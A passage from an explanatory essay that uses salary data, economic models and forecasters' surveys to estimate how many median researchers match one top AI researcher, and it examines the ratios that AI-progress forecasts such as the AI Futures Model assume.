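| Industry, 2001 and 2001–2010 | $595,000 | $120,000 | 5.0 |
| Industry, 2021 and 2011–2021 | $1,940,000 | $158,000 | 12 |
| Universities, 2001 and 2001–2010 | $301,000 | $99,000 | 3.0 |
| Universities, 2021 and 2011–2021 | $392,000 | $93,000 | 4.2 |

These ratios are rough because they compare one year with the average of a decade, and the figures for industry are somewhat too low because they leave out unexercised stock options. Even so, the ratio in industry more than doubled in about 20 years, while the ratio in universities rose much less. The range of ability in industry may have widened as companies hired more researchers, but probably not by that much, while the stakes grew enormously over the same period.

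Akcigit and colleagues also found that the earnings of researchers who left universities for industry rose by 63% compared with those of similar researchers who moved between universities. Changing employers doesn't suddenly make researchers more able, so most of this increase probably reflects the new employer and job, although some companies may have recognised ability that universities had overlooked.

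Salaries outside universities also depend heavily on the employer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports base pay for technical staff of $52,000 to $109,000 in the European Union's AI Office and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. Senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies earn $241,000 to $422,000, and some earn more than $724,000, not counting any shares.

The largest packages became public in 2025, when Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million to recruit for a new laboratory. According to 宁, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called them cheap compared with the value created. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received $100 million just for signing and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

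An offer can also differ greatly from what someone eventually earns. Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional share-price growth. Tulloch turned it down, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, then announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

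Pay remained very high in 2026. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, cites reports of up to $300 million over four years for top researchers, or $75 million a year, but warns that some figures are inflated. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earned $500,000 to $2 million a year, and OpenAI employees' stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that by November Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month. The largest reported packages are therefore about 60 times the average cost of an Anthropic employee. That average covers all staff, not just researchers, and is probably above the median.

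华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a few people on each company's model team have yearly packages of 100 million yuan or more, while ordinary front-line researchers, the largest group, earn 2 to 3 million. The top packages are therefore at least 33 to 50 times as large. One employee said that an ordinary researcher would now expect at least 2 million, up from 1 million a year earlier, though researchers' ability is very unlikely to have doubled in that time.

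### Secrets, rivals and mistakes

A researcher who changes laboratories brings knowledge that the old employer paid for. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Chinese developers call this knowledge "recipes", which include model size, the mix of training data and the tricks that make training work. 华尔街见闻 reports that one full experiment may cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so a recipe can be worth far more than an ordinary researcher's salary.

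Experience with large training runs is scarce partly because compute is scarce. A headhunter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. An equally able researcher who has never had enough chips can't offer that experience. Unlike the premium for research skill, the premium for knowing a particular training recipe should fade once the new employer has learned it.

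A laboratory may also pay to keep a researcher away from competitors. 宁 argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. If a departure would cost a laboratory $50 million in research and another $30 million in sales lost to a stronger rival, it should pay up to $80 million more than the cost of a replacement, although the researcher's own work accounts for only $50 million of that. But high pay doesn't always keep people. According to one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

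Competition between laboratories can raise pay further. Epoch AI suggests that they may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, someone who raises a laboratory's chance of winning by one in 100,000 is worth $100 million to it. Much of that gain comes at the expense of rivals, so the researcher could be worth far less to society. Epoch AI compares this with the large sums that high-frequency traders spend to trade slightly faster.

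Epoch AI points out that many top researchers also manage teams. Their pay then partly reflects responsibility for other people's work, so comparing it with the pay of someone who manages nobody compares two different jobs.

Bargaining and employers' mistakes affect pay more when employers have a lot of money. The four largest cloud companies reportedly plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. A $75 million package is about 0.01% of that, so overpaying one researcher would make little difference to such a company's finances. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that laboratories misjudge how much researcher quality matters.

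When some employers overpay, their competitors may have to pay more too. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives doubles because the other companies have to compete. By the same formula, if 20% of companies do so, pay rises to about 4.6 times its old level. Only a handful of laboratories compete for top AI researchers, so one laboratory that bids high only for them could raise their pay a lot without raising the median researcher's.

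No public data show how much each of these explanations contributes. Secrets and rivalry affect pay most when someone might change employers, so people who don't want to move may earn less than equally good colleagues who threaten to leave.

### When pay understates the difference

Pay can also make top researchers look closer to the median than they are. Many employers use pay scales that limit how much more one person can earn than another, whatever their ability. In the EU's AI Office, the highest base salary for technical staff is only about twice the lowest. Large pay gaps can cause resentment among colleagues, so private employers also have a reason to limit them.

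Even highly paid people may receive only a small part of the extra value they create. Marginal Revolution cites evidence that successful chief executives earn less than they add to their companies' value. In research published in 2008, Marko Terviö asked what would happen if the top 1,000 chief executives were all only as talented as the 1,000th. Gabaix and Landier cite a 2003 draft's estimate that the economy would lose $25 to $37 billion. The 1,000 executives together earned $5 billion, at most a fifth of that loss.

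A similar compression appears within companies. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to executives below the top and find that pay rises with only the cube root of a job's impact, so a job with eight times the impact of another pays twice as much. If a top AI researcher's job has much more impact than the median researcher's, the ratio of their pay could understate the ratio of their impact.

Companies also can't charge for every benefit of a discovery. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and rivals then built products on it. No employer would include its competitors' gains in a researcher's pay. Secrecy may have reduced these gains since then, though methods still spread when people change jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving, researchers who went to industry published about 64% fewer papers than those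 who moved between universities.

### What a pay ratio can bound

Pay most clearly shows the minimum difference in value that an employer expects between two researchers. A laboratory that pays one researcher $75 million when it could hire a median researcher for $1.5 million must expect the first to be worth at least $73.5 million more. If the laboratory has $10 billion of research compute and cares only about what that compute yields, the difference is at least 0.7% of the yield.

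An employer's refusal to match an offer sets a maximum on what it expects to gain from hiring the researcher. If a laboratory with $5 billion of compute could afford the same researcher but won't match the offer, it must expect to gain less than $73.5 million, or about 1.5% of its yield. Both this maximum and the minimum implied by an offer depend on employers' beliefs, which may be wrong. The sums offered may also include payment for secrets or for keeping the researcher away from a rival.

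Converting a pay ratio into a ratio of value requires two more numbers. Let m be the fraction of the median researcher's value that the median researcher receives as pay, and let s be the fraction of the *extra* value that the top researcher receives. Then

pay ratio − 1 = (s ÷ m) × (value ratio − 1)

In the earlier example, the median researcher received $1 million of $50 million, so m was 2%. The top researcher received all of the extra value, so s was 100%. So the top researcher was worth twice as much as the median researcher but was paid 51 times as much. The pay ratio is larger than the value ratio when s is larger than m, and smaller when s is smaller than m.

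The table applies the formula to a pay ratio of 50, the upper figure in the Chinese comparison. In three of its rows, s is 20%, the upper estimate for chief executives.

| Top researcher's share of extra value (s) | Median researcher's share of own value (m) | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 50 |
| 20% | 50% | 124 |

Nobody outside the laboratories knows s or m, so it is hard for forecasters to infer differences in skill from salaries. If a top researcher is paid 50 times as much as the median researcher, they could be worth twice as much or more than a hundred times as much.

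## How many median researchers match one top researcher

Even if a laboratory knew exactly how much better its top researchers were than its median ones, it would still have to convert that advantage into a number of people. The answer depends on how much faster the laboratory would progress with a larger staff. A common model is

pace = quality × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers, quality is 1 for a median staff, and λ is the parallel-labour exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace by only 41%, because some of the extra people repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

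A staff of N top researchers, each q times as good as the median, progresses at a pace of q × N^λ. A median staff k times as large progresses at (kN)^λ, or k^λ × N^λ. The two are equal when k^λ = q, so

k = q^(1/λ)

This k is the headcount equivalent for a whole staff. In the hypothetical laboratory that needed nine times the staff to triple its pace, λ was 0.5.

| | q = 3.7 | q = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|
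| λ = 1 | 3.7 | 6.25 |
| λ = 0.5 | about 14 | about 39 |
| λ = 0.35 | about 42 | about 190 |
| λ = 0.2 | about 690 | about 9,500 |

Both values of q come from forecasts of AI progress. The 3.7 comes from an assumption about research taste, and the 6.25 comes from a survey about the pace of whole companies. The answer depends far more on the exponent λ than on which of these values is used. At q = 3.7, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the answer by nearly 190.

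### Where λ comes from

Nobody has published a measurement of λ at an AI laboratory. The AI Futures Model assumes a λ of about 0.5 for coding labour. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, implies a λ between about 0.1 and 0.35. Kwa calls the assumptions behind it "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around.

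These two exponents measure slightly different things. The 0.5 covers only the losses from having many coders work in parallel, and the AI Futures Model accounts for limited compute separately. Kwa's exponent applies when staff grows but compute doesn't, so it also includes the losses from sharing the same compute among more people.

Economists have estimated similar exponents from data on research inputs and the new knowledge they produce. The average is about 0.2, but the estimates vary widely and tend to be higher when the input is labour. They also show some publication bias. An exponent for a whole economy may not apply to a single laboratory.

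Data on AI research are weak too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the returns to research on language models, using the number of published papers in the field as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill consider such measures very imperfect. Historical data also mix the effect of extra researchers getting in each other's way with the effect of ideas getting harder to find as a field advances.

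Trammell suggests separating the two by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and measuring how progress changes with group size. He says the question has barely been studied.

He also argues that no constant exponent can hold for very large staffs. With λ = 0.5, a robot factory with a million times as many engineers would improve a thousand times as fast. But engineers have to find a change, make it and test it before they can build on it, so no number of them could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An answer such as 9,500 may therefore mean that no number of median researchers would be enough. (The forecaster Tom Davidson avoids comparing a genius directly with a crowd by chaining together many small steps in quality.)

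### Adding one person

The formula compares two whole staffs. For a laboratory that hires one top researcher, the answer depends on how that person affects everyone else's work.

Suppose a laboratory with 100 Bens hires one Ada, who is 3.7 times as good, and λ is 0.5. The table shows how much the pace rises under each of three assumptions, and how many extra Bens would have raised it by the same amount.

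| How Ada contributes | Rise in pace | Extra Bens for the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| She raises the average quality of the staff | 3.2% | 6.5 |
| She works beside the others as the equivalent of 14 Bens | 6.6% | 14 |
| She directs everyone's work, which becomes as good as hers | 272% | about 1,280 |

The AI Futures Model averages research taste across the staff, as in the first row, which probably undervalues people who choose projects for others. The third row is an upper limit, since one person can't closely direct 100 people, and some of Ada's advantage may come from work she has to do herself.

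In the first two rows, a second Ada adds nearly as much as the first did. In the third, she adds almost nothing, because everyone is already following good directions. A laboratory therefore can't calculate the value of a staff of top researchers by multiplying the value of the first one by the number it hires.

### Harder problems

Ada's advantage also depends on how good an idea has to be to be useful. Suppose the value of each person's ideas is log-normal with σ = 1, and Ada's typical idea is worth 3.7 times Ben's. Her average on the logarithmic scale is then 1.31 standard deviations (ln 3.7) above his. These numbers are close to Sinatra and colleagues' estimates for physicists.

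Now suppose that only ideas at least 2 standard deviations above Ben's average are useful. Then 2.3% of Ben's ideas are useful. The same threshold is only 0.69 standard deviations above Ada's average, so 24% of her ideas are useful, about 11 times Ben's share.

| Height of the bar, in standard deviations | Value needed ÷ Ben's typical idea | Ben's success rate | Ada's success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
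| 0 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 22 | 34 |
| 4 | 55 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 280 | about 110 |

If everyone has the same number of ideas, matching Ada's successes takes about two researchers like Ben on an easy problem and about 110 on a very hard one, though her ideas are on average 3.7 times as good as his in both cases.

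This growth with difficulty depends on the log-normal shape. If the value of ideas had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2, like the one Redner found in citations, Ada would clear any high bar about 14 times as often as Ben (3.7 squared).

### Finding the good idea

A large group of researchers that produces one brilliant idea still has to recognise it. Suppose a quick review passes every brilliant idea and 1% of the others, and only an expensive experiment can distinguish between the ideas that pass.

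With the bar at 4, Ada needs about 280 ideas for one success. The review passes about three bad ideas along with the good one, so the laboratory runs about four experiments. The Bens need 32,000 ideas for one success, and the review passes about 316 bad ones. To match Ada, the laboratory therefore pays for about 110 times as many researchers and 80 times as many experiments. With the bar at 2, Ada and the Bens each need only one or two experiments per success.

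A real review could easily be worse than this one, given how little the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed before they discussed the proposals.

Trying many ideas works much better when each test is quick and takes little compute. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes, each with a training run of about five minutes on one chip. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. The other 97% hardly mattered because each test took so little time and compute. But Cunningham and Shetty suggest that pretraining a large model is harder for agents to improve, because testing whether a change works at scale takes so much time and money.

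### A fixed number of experiments

If a laboratory can't run more experiments, it may not be able to match a top researcher with any number of median ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a superstar gets three insights from ten large experiments, while a very good researcher gets two. Whether more people would help in that case depends on why the superstar does better.

If the superstar chooses better experiments, adding researchers only produces more proposals for the same ten places. At two insights per ten experiments, the laboratory would need 15 experiments to match the superstar's three insights. The superstar is therefore worth 50% more experiment compute, but no number of colleagues can replace the superstar unless they can choose better experiments by pooling their judgement.

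If the superstar is better at interpreting results, a few colleagues with different blind spots might be enough to match them. Suppose the ten experiments contain three possible insights, and each very good researcher notices two of them at random. Two researchers together would find all three two-thirds of the time, and three would do so eight times out of nine.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still hold progress back, despite 900 times as much thinking. Five opinions about a hypothetical are weak evidence, but they agree with the reasoning above.

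### Picking apples

Even with unlimited compute, a crowd may run out of ideas that its members are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree. AI agents pick the low apples quickly, but only people can reach the high ones. Everyone finds apples at a rate proportional to the number still within reach. The fraction of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−aA − bB) + (1 − h) × e^(−bB)

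where h is the fraction within the agents' reach, A and B are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for h, but it has nothing to do with the parallel-labour exponent.) The first term is the low apples and the second is the high ones. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term.

The same equation can describe median and top researchers. Suppose a field has 100 undiscovered ideas. Ada, a top researcher, could find any of them, while the Bens, who are median researchers, could find only 60. Each person finds 20% of the remaining ideas they are able to find every year. The table compares Ada working alone with a group of Bens who start from the same 100 ideas.

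| Ada's years of work | Ideas she finds | Years of Bens' work needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 49 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 67 | no number is enough |

In her first year, Ada is worth about two Bens. After five years, she has found more ideas than any number of Bens ever could. Each extra Ben finds fewer new ideas than the last because they all search the same 60.

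The laboratory may still do best to hire both Adas and Bens. Suppose five Bens cost as much as one Ada. By Cunningham and Shetty's formula for dividing a budget, the laboratory should hire only Bens until they have found five-sixths of the ideas within their reach, then spend the rest of its budget on Adas.

Cunningham and Shetty applied the model to the AI agents available in March 2026. From a loose reading of the evidence, they estimated that the agents contributed the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied optimisation problem, though a second run would have added less. More capable agents can find harder improvements, so these estimates will soon be out of date. The prediction that similar searchers duplicate each other's work does not depend on them.

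The model leaves out several things that could help a crowd, such as people's ability to avoid ideas that others are already pursuing. Cunningham and Shetty aren't sure how much that would change the results. They also assume that one discovery doesn't bring new ideas within everyone's reach. If Ada's discoveries did that, she would make the Bens more productive, and it would take even more of them to replace her.

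### Copies of one mind

Median human researchers have different training and experience, so some of them will notice what others miss. Copies of one AI system are much less varied, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more copies doesn't cancel those mistakes out.

Suppose a laboratory asks n judges to estimate how promising a proposal is and takes the average. If every judge's errors are equally large and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the group is as accurate as

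n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten independent ones. With 0.5 they are worth two, and with 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Identical copies that have read the same material might be near the last figure. A laboratory can lower the correlation by giving them different instructions or information, or by letting chance vary their answers.

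Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, even an AI system as able as Einstein would be worth less in large numbers than its individual ability implies.

There is some evidence that current AI systems' research ideas lack diversity. Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader* reports that Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang compared 37,802 research ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same areas. The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers and stayed closer to the literature they started from. Papers that resembled the AI ideas also tended to get fewer citations. Tang and Yang used six language models, so the similarity isn't specific to one system. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because human papers have been through a long process of selection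 and revision, unlike newly generated ideas.

Scientific American describes a near collision between two papers on unclonable encryption, a specialised part of quantum cryptography, as an example of what can happen when researchers separately ask the same model the same question. People made the same discoveries independently long before AI, so one case doesn't show that this has become more common.

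Copies of an AI system have some advantages over new employees. A laboratory that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy is equally good. Trammell notes that copies can share code and results without years of training, and expects that developers could eventually make a team of AI systems more diverse than a human one. Until they do, matching a top researcher could take many more copies of a median-level system than median people.

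### The case for ordinary researchers

The calculations so far assume that enough median researchers could replace a top researcher. But top researchers may need the work of ordinary ones. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to astonishingly mediocre people. The *Ortega hypothesis*, named after him, is that the best research depends on a mass of ordinary work. The rival *Newton hypothesis*, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that the best research builds mainly on other outstanding research.

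If the Ortega hypothesis is right, a top researcher's record overstates what that person could have done alone, and a laboratory that hired only top researchers might produce less than their records suggest.

Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by looking at whose work physicists cite. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews this literature, they took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and examined its references. Physicists at the top nine departments were 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations, so they were cited 5.6 times as often per person as physicists elsewhere. Cole and Cole found that even relatively minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists, and concluded that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build.

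Much of the other work went almost unnoticed. The Spectator (1972), citing the study, reported that 47% of the papers published in the *Physical Review* in 1962 were cited at most once in the 1966 index. It also warned that authors sometimes cite a paper to flatter a colleague or show off their reading.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), using papers published in 2003, including 366,974 in the physical sciences. They grouped these papers, and the earlier work they cited, by number of citations. If the Ortega hypothesis were right, highly cited papers would refer to moderately cited work as often as other papers did. In all four broad fields they studied, the most cited 1% of papers referred to earlier papers in the top 1% more often than other papers did. The difference was large in the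 life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

Authors may cite famous papers without relying on them. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* examines 24,000 papers, of which 44 had at least 500 citations. If authors simply copied references from earlier papers, about 40 of 24,000 equally good papers would reach that level.

Bornmann and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their test with only references to year-old papers. Few earlier reference lists could have included such recent papers, and nobody yet knew how many citations they would get. The pattern hardly changed. But authors could still have favoured recent papers by well-known people or in well-known journals.

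Both tests show that outstanding work gets more than its share of references, but they don't show that science could do without other work. Physicists outside the top nine departments still received 40% of the citations in Cole and Cole's sample. In the life and health sciences, the top 1% of papers received somewhat more than 20% of the references that Bornmann and colleagues studied, so most references went to other papers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the leading papers could have been written without the moderately cited work they used. References also leave out most technical help. According to *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023), the evidence generally favours the Newton hypothesis, but a direct test is still missing.

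Outstanding papers don't always come from outstanding researchers. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists' careers, if everyone writes the same number of papers, only about a tenth of the most cited 1% of papers come from scientists in the top 1% by Q. Even if the best research builds almost entirely on earlier outstanding papers, most of those papers may come from people outside the very top.

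Ordinary work could matter most where a project can't proceed without it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which slow progress on some holds back the rest. Jones applies the model to AI, but the arithmetic also works for people. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on tasks such as choosing experiments, and Ada becomes so good at them that they cost nothing. If strong work on one task can't make up for weak work on another, moving all the money to the remaining tasks only doubles the pace. Under a milder assumption about bottlenecks (an exponent of −1 in Jones's model), the pace rises fourfold. As the laboratory nears whichever limit applies, it gains less from each further improvement in Ada's work, so it eventually benefits more from help with the tasks she can't speed up.

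## The ratios AI forecasts assume and where they come from

Forecasters who model automated AI research have to estimate the gap between a company's median and best researchers. Nobody has measured this gap, so they rely on intuition and small surveys of AI company employees. According to *TastyBench*, a project that tests whether AI models can predict which research approaches will succeed, little earlier work has looked at how much AI research would speed up if research taste improved.

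### A survey of eight friends

For the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight of their friends between November 2024 and March 2025. All eight were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their answers are pace ratios, because the question was how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median.

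The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing any answers. The median for experiment selection alone was 3.25. If the effects of experiment selection and everything else (mostly writing and running the experiments) multiply, everything else contributes a factor of about 1.9, though medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly.

Eight answers give only a vague idea of what researchers in general would say. The median of eight numbers is midway between the fourth and the fifth, so a median of 6.25 could come from middle answers of 5 and 7.5, or of 2.5 and 10. Even for a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest.

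The respondents also weren't a random sample. They were friends of two forecasters who expect very fast AI progress, and may well share some of their views, including the view that great researchers make an enormous difference. But their answers were higher than the forecasters' own guess, so they weren't just repeating what the forecasters believed.

Another survey suggests that such guesses depend heavily on how the question is asked. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used Forethought's interviews with five researchers, who imagined 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would be, the five gave answers from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric average of about 5. They also estimated the separate gains from changes such as catching bugs before an experiment runs or running smaller experiments. Multiplied together, those gains averaged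 14, almost three times the average of the direct answers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite their conversations with researchers at AI companies and differences in salary as reasons to believe in a large gap. The conversations may not be independent of the survey, since the eight friends surveyed work or worked at such companies. The salaries are weak evidence because of the superstar effect.

### Labour or progress

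The survey question is also ambiguous, because "everyone as good as the best" could mean either a varied staff who all reach the same standard or a thousand copies of one person. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the survey both ways in different parts of the forecast. They also guess that replacing a varied staff with copies would multiply the pace by between 0.28 and 0.95, because copies share their blind spots. Two respondents who disagreed only about what the question meant could therefore give answers a factor of three apart.

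A more serious ambiguity is whether the ratio compares the value of people's labour or the progress that results from it. When Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher, they measure the gap between the median and best researchers by skill, leaving out the effect of limited compute. But the survey asked how fast research would go, and limited compute slows research.

The same forecast reports an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. Their median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more compute. If a whole staff works ten times as fast and the company buys no more chips, each hour of work has a tenth of the compute, so progress speeds up by a factor of 10 × 0.4, or 4. More generally, a staff that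 works s times as fast progresses about s^0.6 times as fast.

By this formula, people who work 6.25 times as fast would only triple the pace. They would have to work 21 times as fast to raise it 6.25-fold through speed alone.

Better research taste avoids this penalty because it gets more out of the same compute. So the 3.25 for experiment selection needs no conversion, and the remaining factor of 1.9 converts to working about three times as fast.

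That is close to what timed programming tests show. In Jørgensen's data, lasting differences in skill put a 99.9th-percentile programmer at 3.0 to 4.3 times the median. The eight friends' answers therefore look reasonable for the coding part of research, at least if the forecasters' guess about compute is roughly right.

The 3.25 for taste has no such check. An engineer can see that a colleague finishes in a day what takes others three days. It is much harder to see that the company learned three times as much from a colleague's experiments as it would have from other people's, because nobody runs the experiments the others would have chosen.

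### Why 6.25 became 2.5

To estimate the benefit of AI systems that match the best researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know what would happen if a company's actual staff, who vary in ability, all rose to that level. They judged that the speedup would be half what a company made up entirely of median researchers would get from the same change.

They halved the 6.25-fold difference in pace between an all-median company and an all-best one on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root. Going from an all-median company to a real one therefore multiplies the pace by 2.5, and going from the real one to an all-best one multiplies it by 2.5 again. Their 90% range for the second step is 1.25 to 5, which covers almost every plausible answer, including a company that gains very little from better people.

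The halving implies that a company already gets much of its speed from its best researchers. If a real company is 2.5 times as fast as an all-median one, turning all its researchers into median ones would cut its speed by 60%, even though half of them would get better.

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't offer evidence for choosing half rather than a quarter or three-quarters. They also tried listing the ways AI researchers as good as the best human would speed up research. They estimated that the researchers' higher quality would improve taste by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and their number would improve it by a factor of 2 to 8. Combined with the other items, this gave a total speedup of 417, which they thought was too high, so they preferred the surveys.

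### The AI Futures Model's 3.7

AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The model treats coding and research taste separately, so it uses a ratio for taste alone. It assumes that taste follows a log-normal distribution in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

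The 6.25 included coding, so the figure to compare with 3.7 is the 3.25 for experiment selection. The change from 6.25 to 3.7 therefore doesn't mean the forecasters became more cautious.

Even those two may be consistent, because the survey question was about the best person in a company and the model uses a percentile. The best of 100 people is at about the 99th percentile, and the best of 1,000 is at about the 99.9th. If the friends were thinking of a group of 100, an answer of 3.25 implies that someone at the 99.9th percentile has 4.8 times the median taste. If they were thinking of 3,000, it implies 2.9 times.

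The figure of 3.7 was Lifland's own central estimate. The forecasters acknowledge that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, Lifland raised the estimate to 4. Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, chose 4.35, and Kokotajlo stayed at 4. A then unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation, influenced both Lifland and Halstead. Halstead reported that in the preliminary results, the AI model Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers.

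That result is a good reason to expect AI systems' taste to improve faster than the forecasters had thought. The forecasters didn't explain why it should also widen the gap between median and top humans, and that connection is less obvious. The change is small compared with the uncertainty, since all three estimates are within the range of 2.9 to 4.8 that the original survey answer allows.

### Twelve opinions about the shape

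A second survey, with 12 respondents, provides evidence on whether taste is log-normal. If it is, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, whether someone moves up from the median or from the 90th percentile. So the forecasters used the answers to compare how much the logarithm of taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with how much it rises per standard deviation between the median and the best.

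If taste is log-normal, dividing the first rate by the second gives exactly 1. The median result was 1.01 if "the best" means the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. A power law with any exponent would have given about 1.27 and 1.31, because the gaps between people widen faster towards the top than in a log-normal distribution.

The answers therefore fit a log-normal better, but the respondents would have needed very fine judgement to tell the two distributions apart. Suppose the best of 1,000 researchers has four times the median taste. The 90th percentile is then 1.8 times the median under a log-normal and 1.4 times under a power law. Probably no one can tell from experience whether the hundredth-best researcher in a company that size has 1.4 or 1.8 times the taste of the five-hundredth. One of the forecasters said to take the results "with a huge grain of salt".

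### How much a company gains from its best people

The AI Futures Model differs from the takeoff forecast on how far a real company is ahead of an all-median one. It sets a company's taste equal to the mean taste of its researchers. The mean of a log-normal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times the median. A 99.9th percentile of 3.7 times the median implies a σ of 0.42, so the mean is only 1.09 times the median.

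Under this rule, a real company has just 9% more taste than one staffed entirely by median researchers. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile therefore multiplies the company's taste by 3.4 (3.7 ÷ 1.09), so AI systems could still provide almost all of the improvement from the median to that level.

The table applies both rules to the same gaps. Under the halving rule, the last column also shows how far the real company is ahead of an all-median one.

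| Top ÷ median | Real company ÷ all-median company, mean rule | Gain from raising everyone to the top, mean rule | Gain from raising everyone to the top, halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1.08 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3.7 | 1.09 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6.25 | 1.19 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The choice of rule affects the gain more than the choice of ratio does. Under the mean rule, raising the ratio from 3.25 to 4, a larger change than the whole August 2026 revision, increases the gain by about a fifth. Switching from halving to the mean increases it by two-thirds or more. So AI systems at the level of the best researcher get a larger improvement in the later model (3.4 times, in taste alone, compared with 2.5), even though that model starts from a ratio smaller than 6.25.

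The mean rule also implies, oddly, that the most influential people in a laboratory contribute little to its taste. In a company of 1,000, the three best researchers account for only about 1% of the total taste, and replacing all three with median researchers would lower the company's taste by about 0.7%.

Soon after the model's release, a reader who had discussed it with its developers objected that the top 0.3% of people probably add much more than 0.3% × 3.7 to a laboratory's taste, because they can set research directions for everyone else. One of the developers largely agreed, and said the team had intended to replace the mean with another rule but ran out of time. The developer added that a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to represent how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls.

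A rough calculation shows how much control would be enough to reconcile the two rules. Suppose people at the 99.9th percentile decide how to use a fraction w of the experiment compute, and everyone else uses the remainder with average taste. The company's taste is then

3.7w + 1.09(1 − w)

The halving rule gives 1.9, and the formula gives the same value when w is about 0.32. Halving is therefore about right if a handful of top researchers direct about a third of a company's experiments, while the mean is about right if they direct only the experiments they run themselves. A laboratory could work out the share they direct from its own records far more easily than it could measure anyone's taste.

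The amount of compute under someone's name might still be misleading. A research director who approves every large experiment may only be choosing among options that other people have narrowed down, in which case those people's taste matters too.

### Slow corporations

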